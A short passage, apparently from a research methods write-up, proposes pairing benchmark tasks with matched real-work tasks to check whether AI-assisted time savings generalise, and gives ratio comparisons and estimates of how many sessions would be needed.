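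A better solution is to add a second set of tasks from participants' real work. These would be about as long as the benchmark tasks, the agent alone would succeed on them about as often, and graders would apply the same standard to both sets. If the time ratio is 0.64 for the benchmark tasks and 0.80 for the real ones, people with AI take 25% longer on real work than we would expect from the benchmark tasks. Detecting that difference would take about 600 sessions of each kind, with one attempt per task. Detecting a difference between ratios of 0.5 and 0.9 would take about 90 of each.
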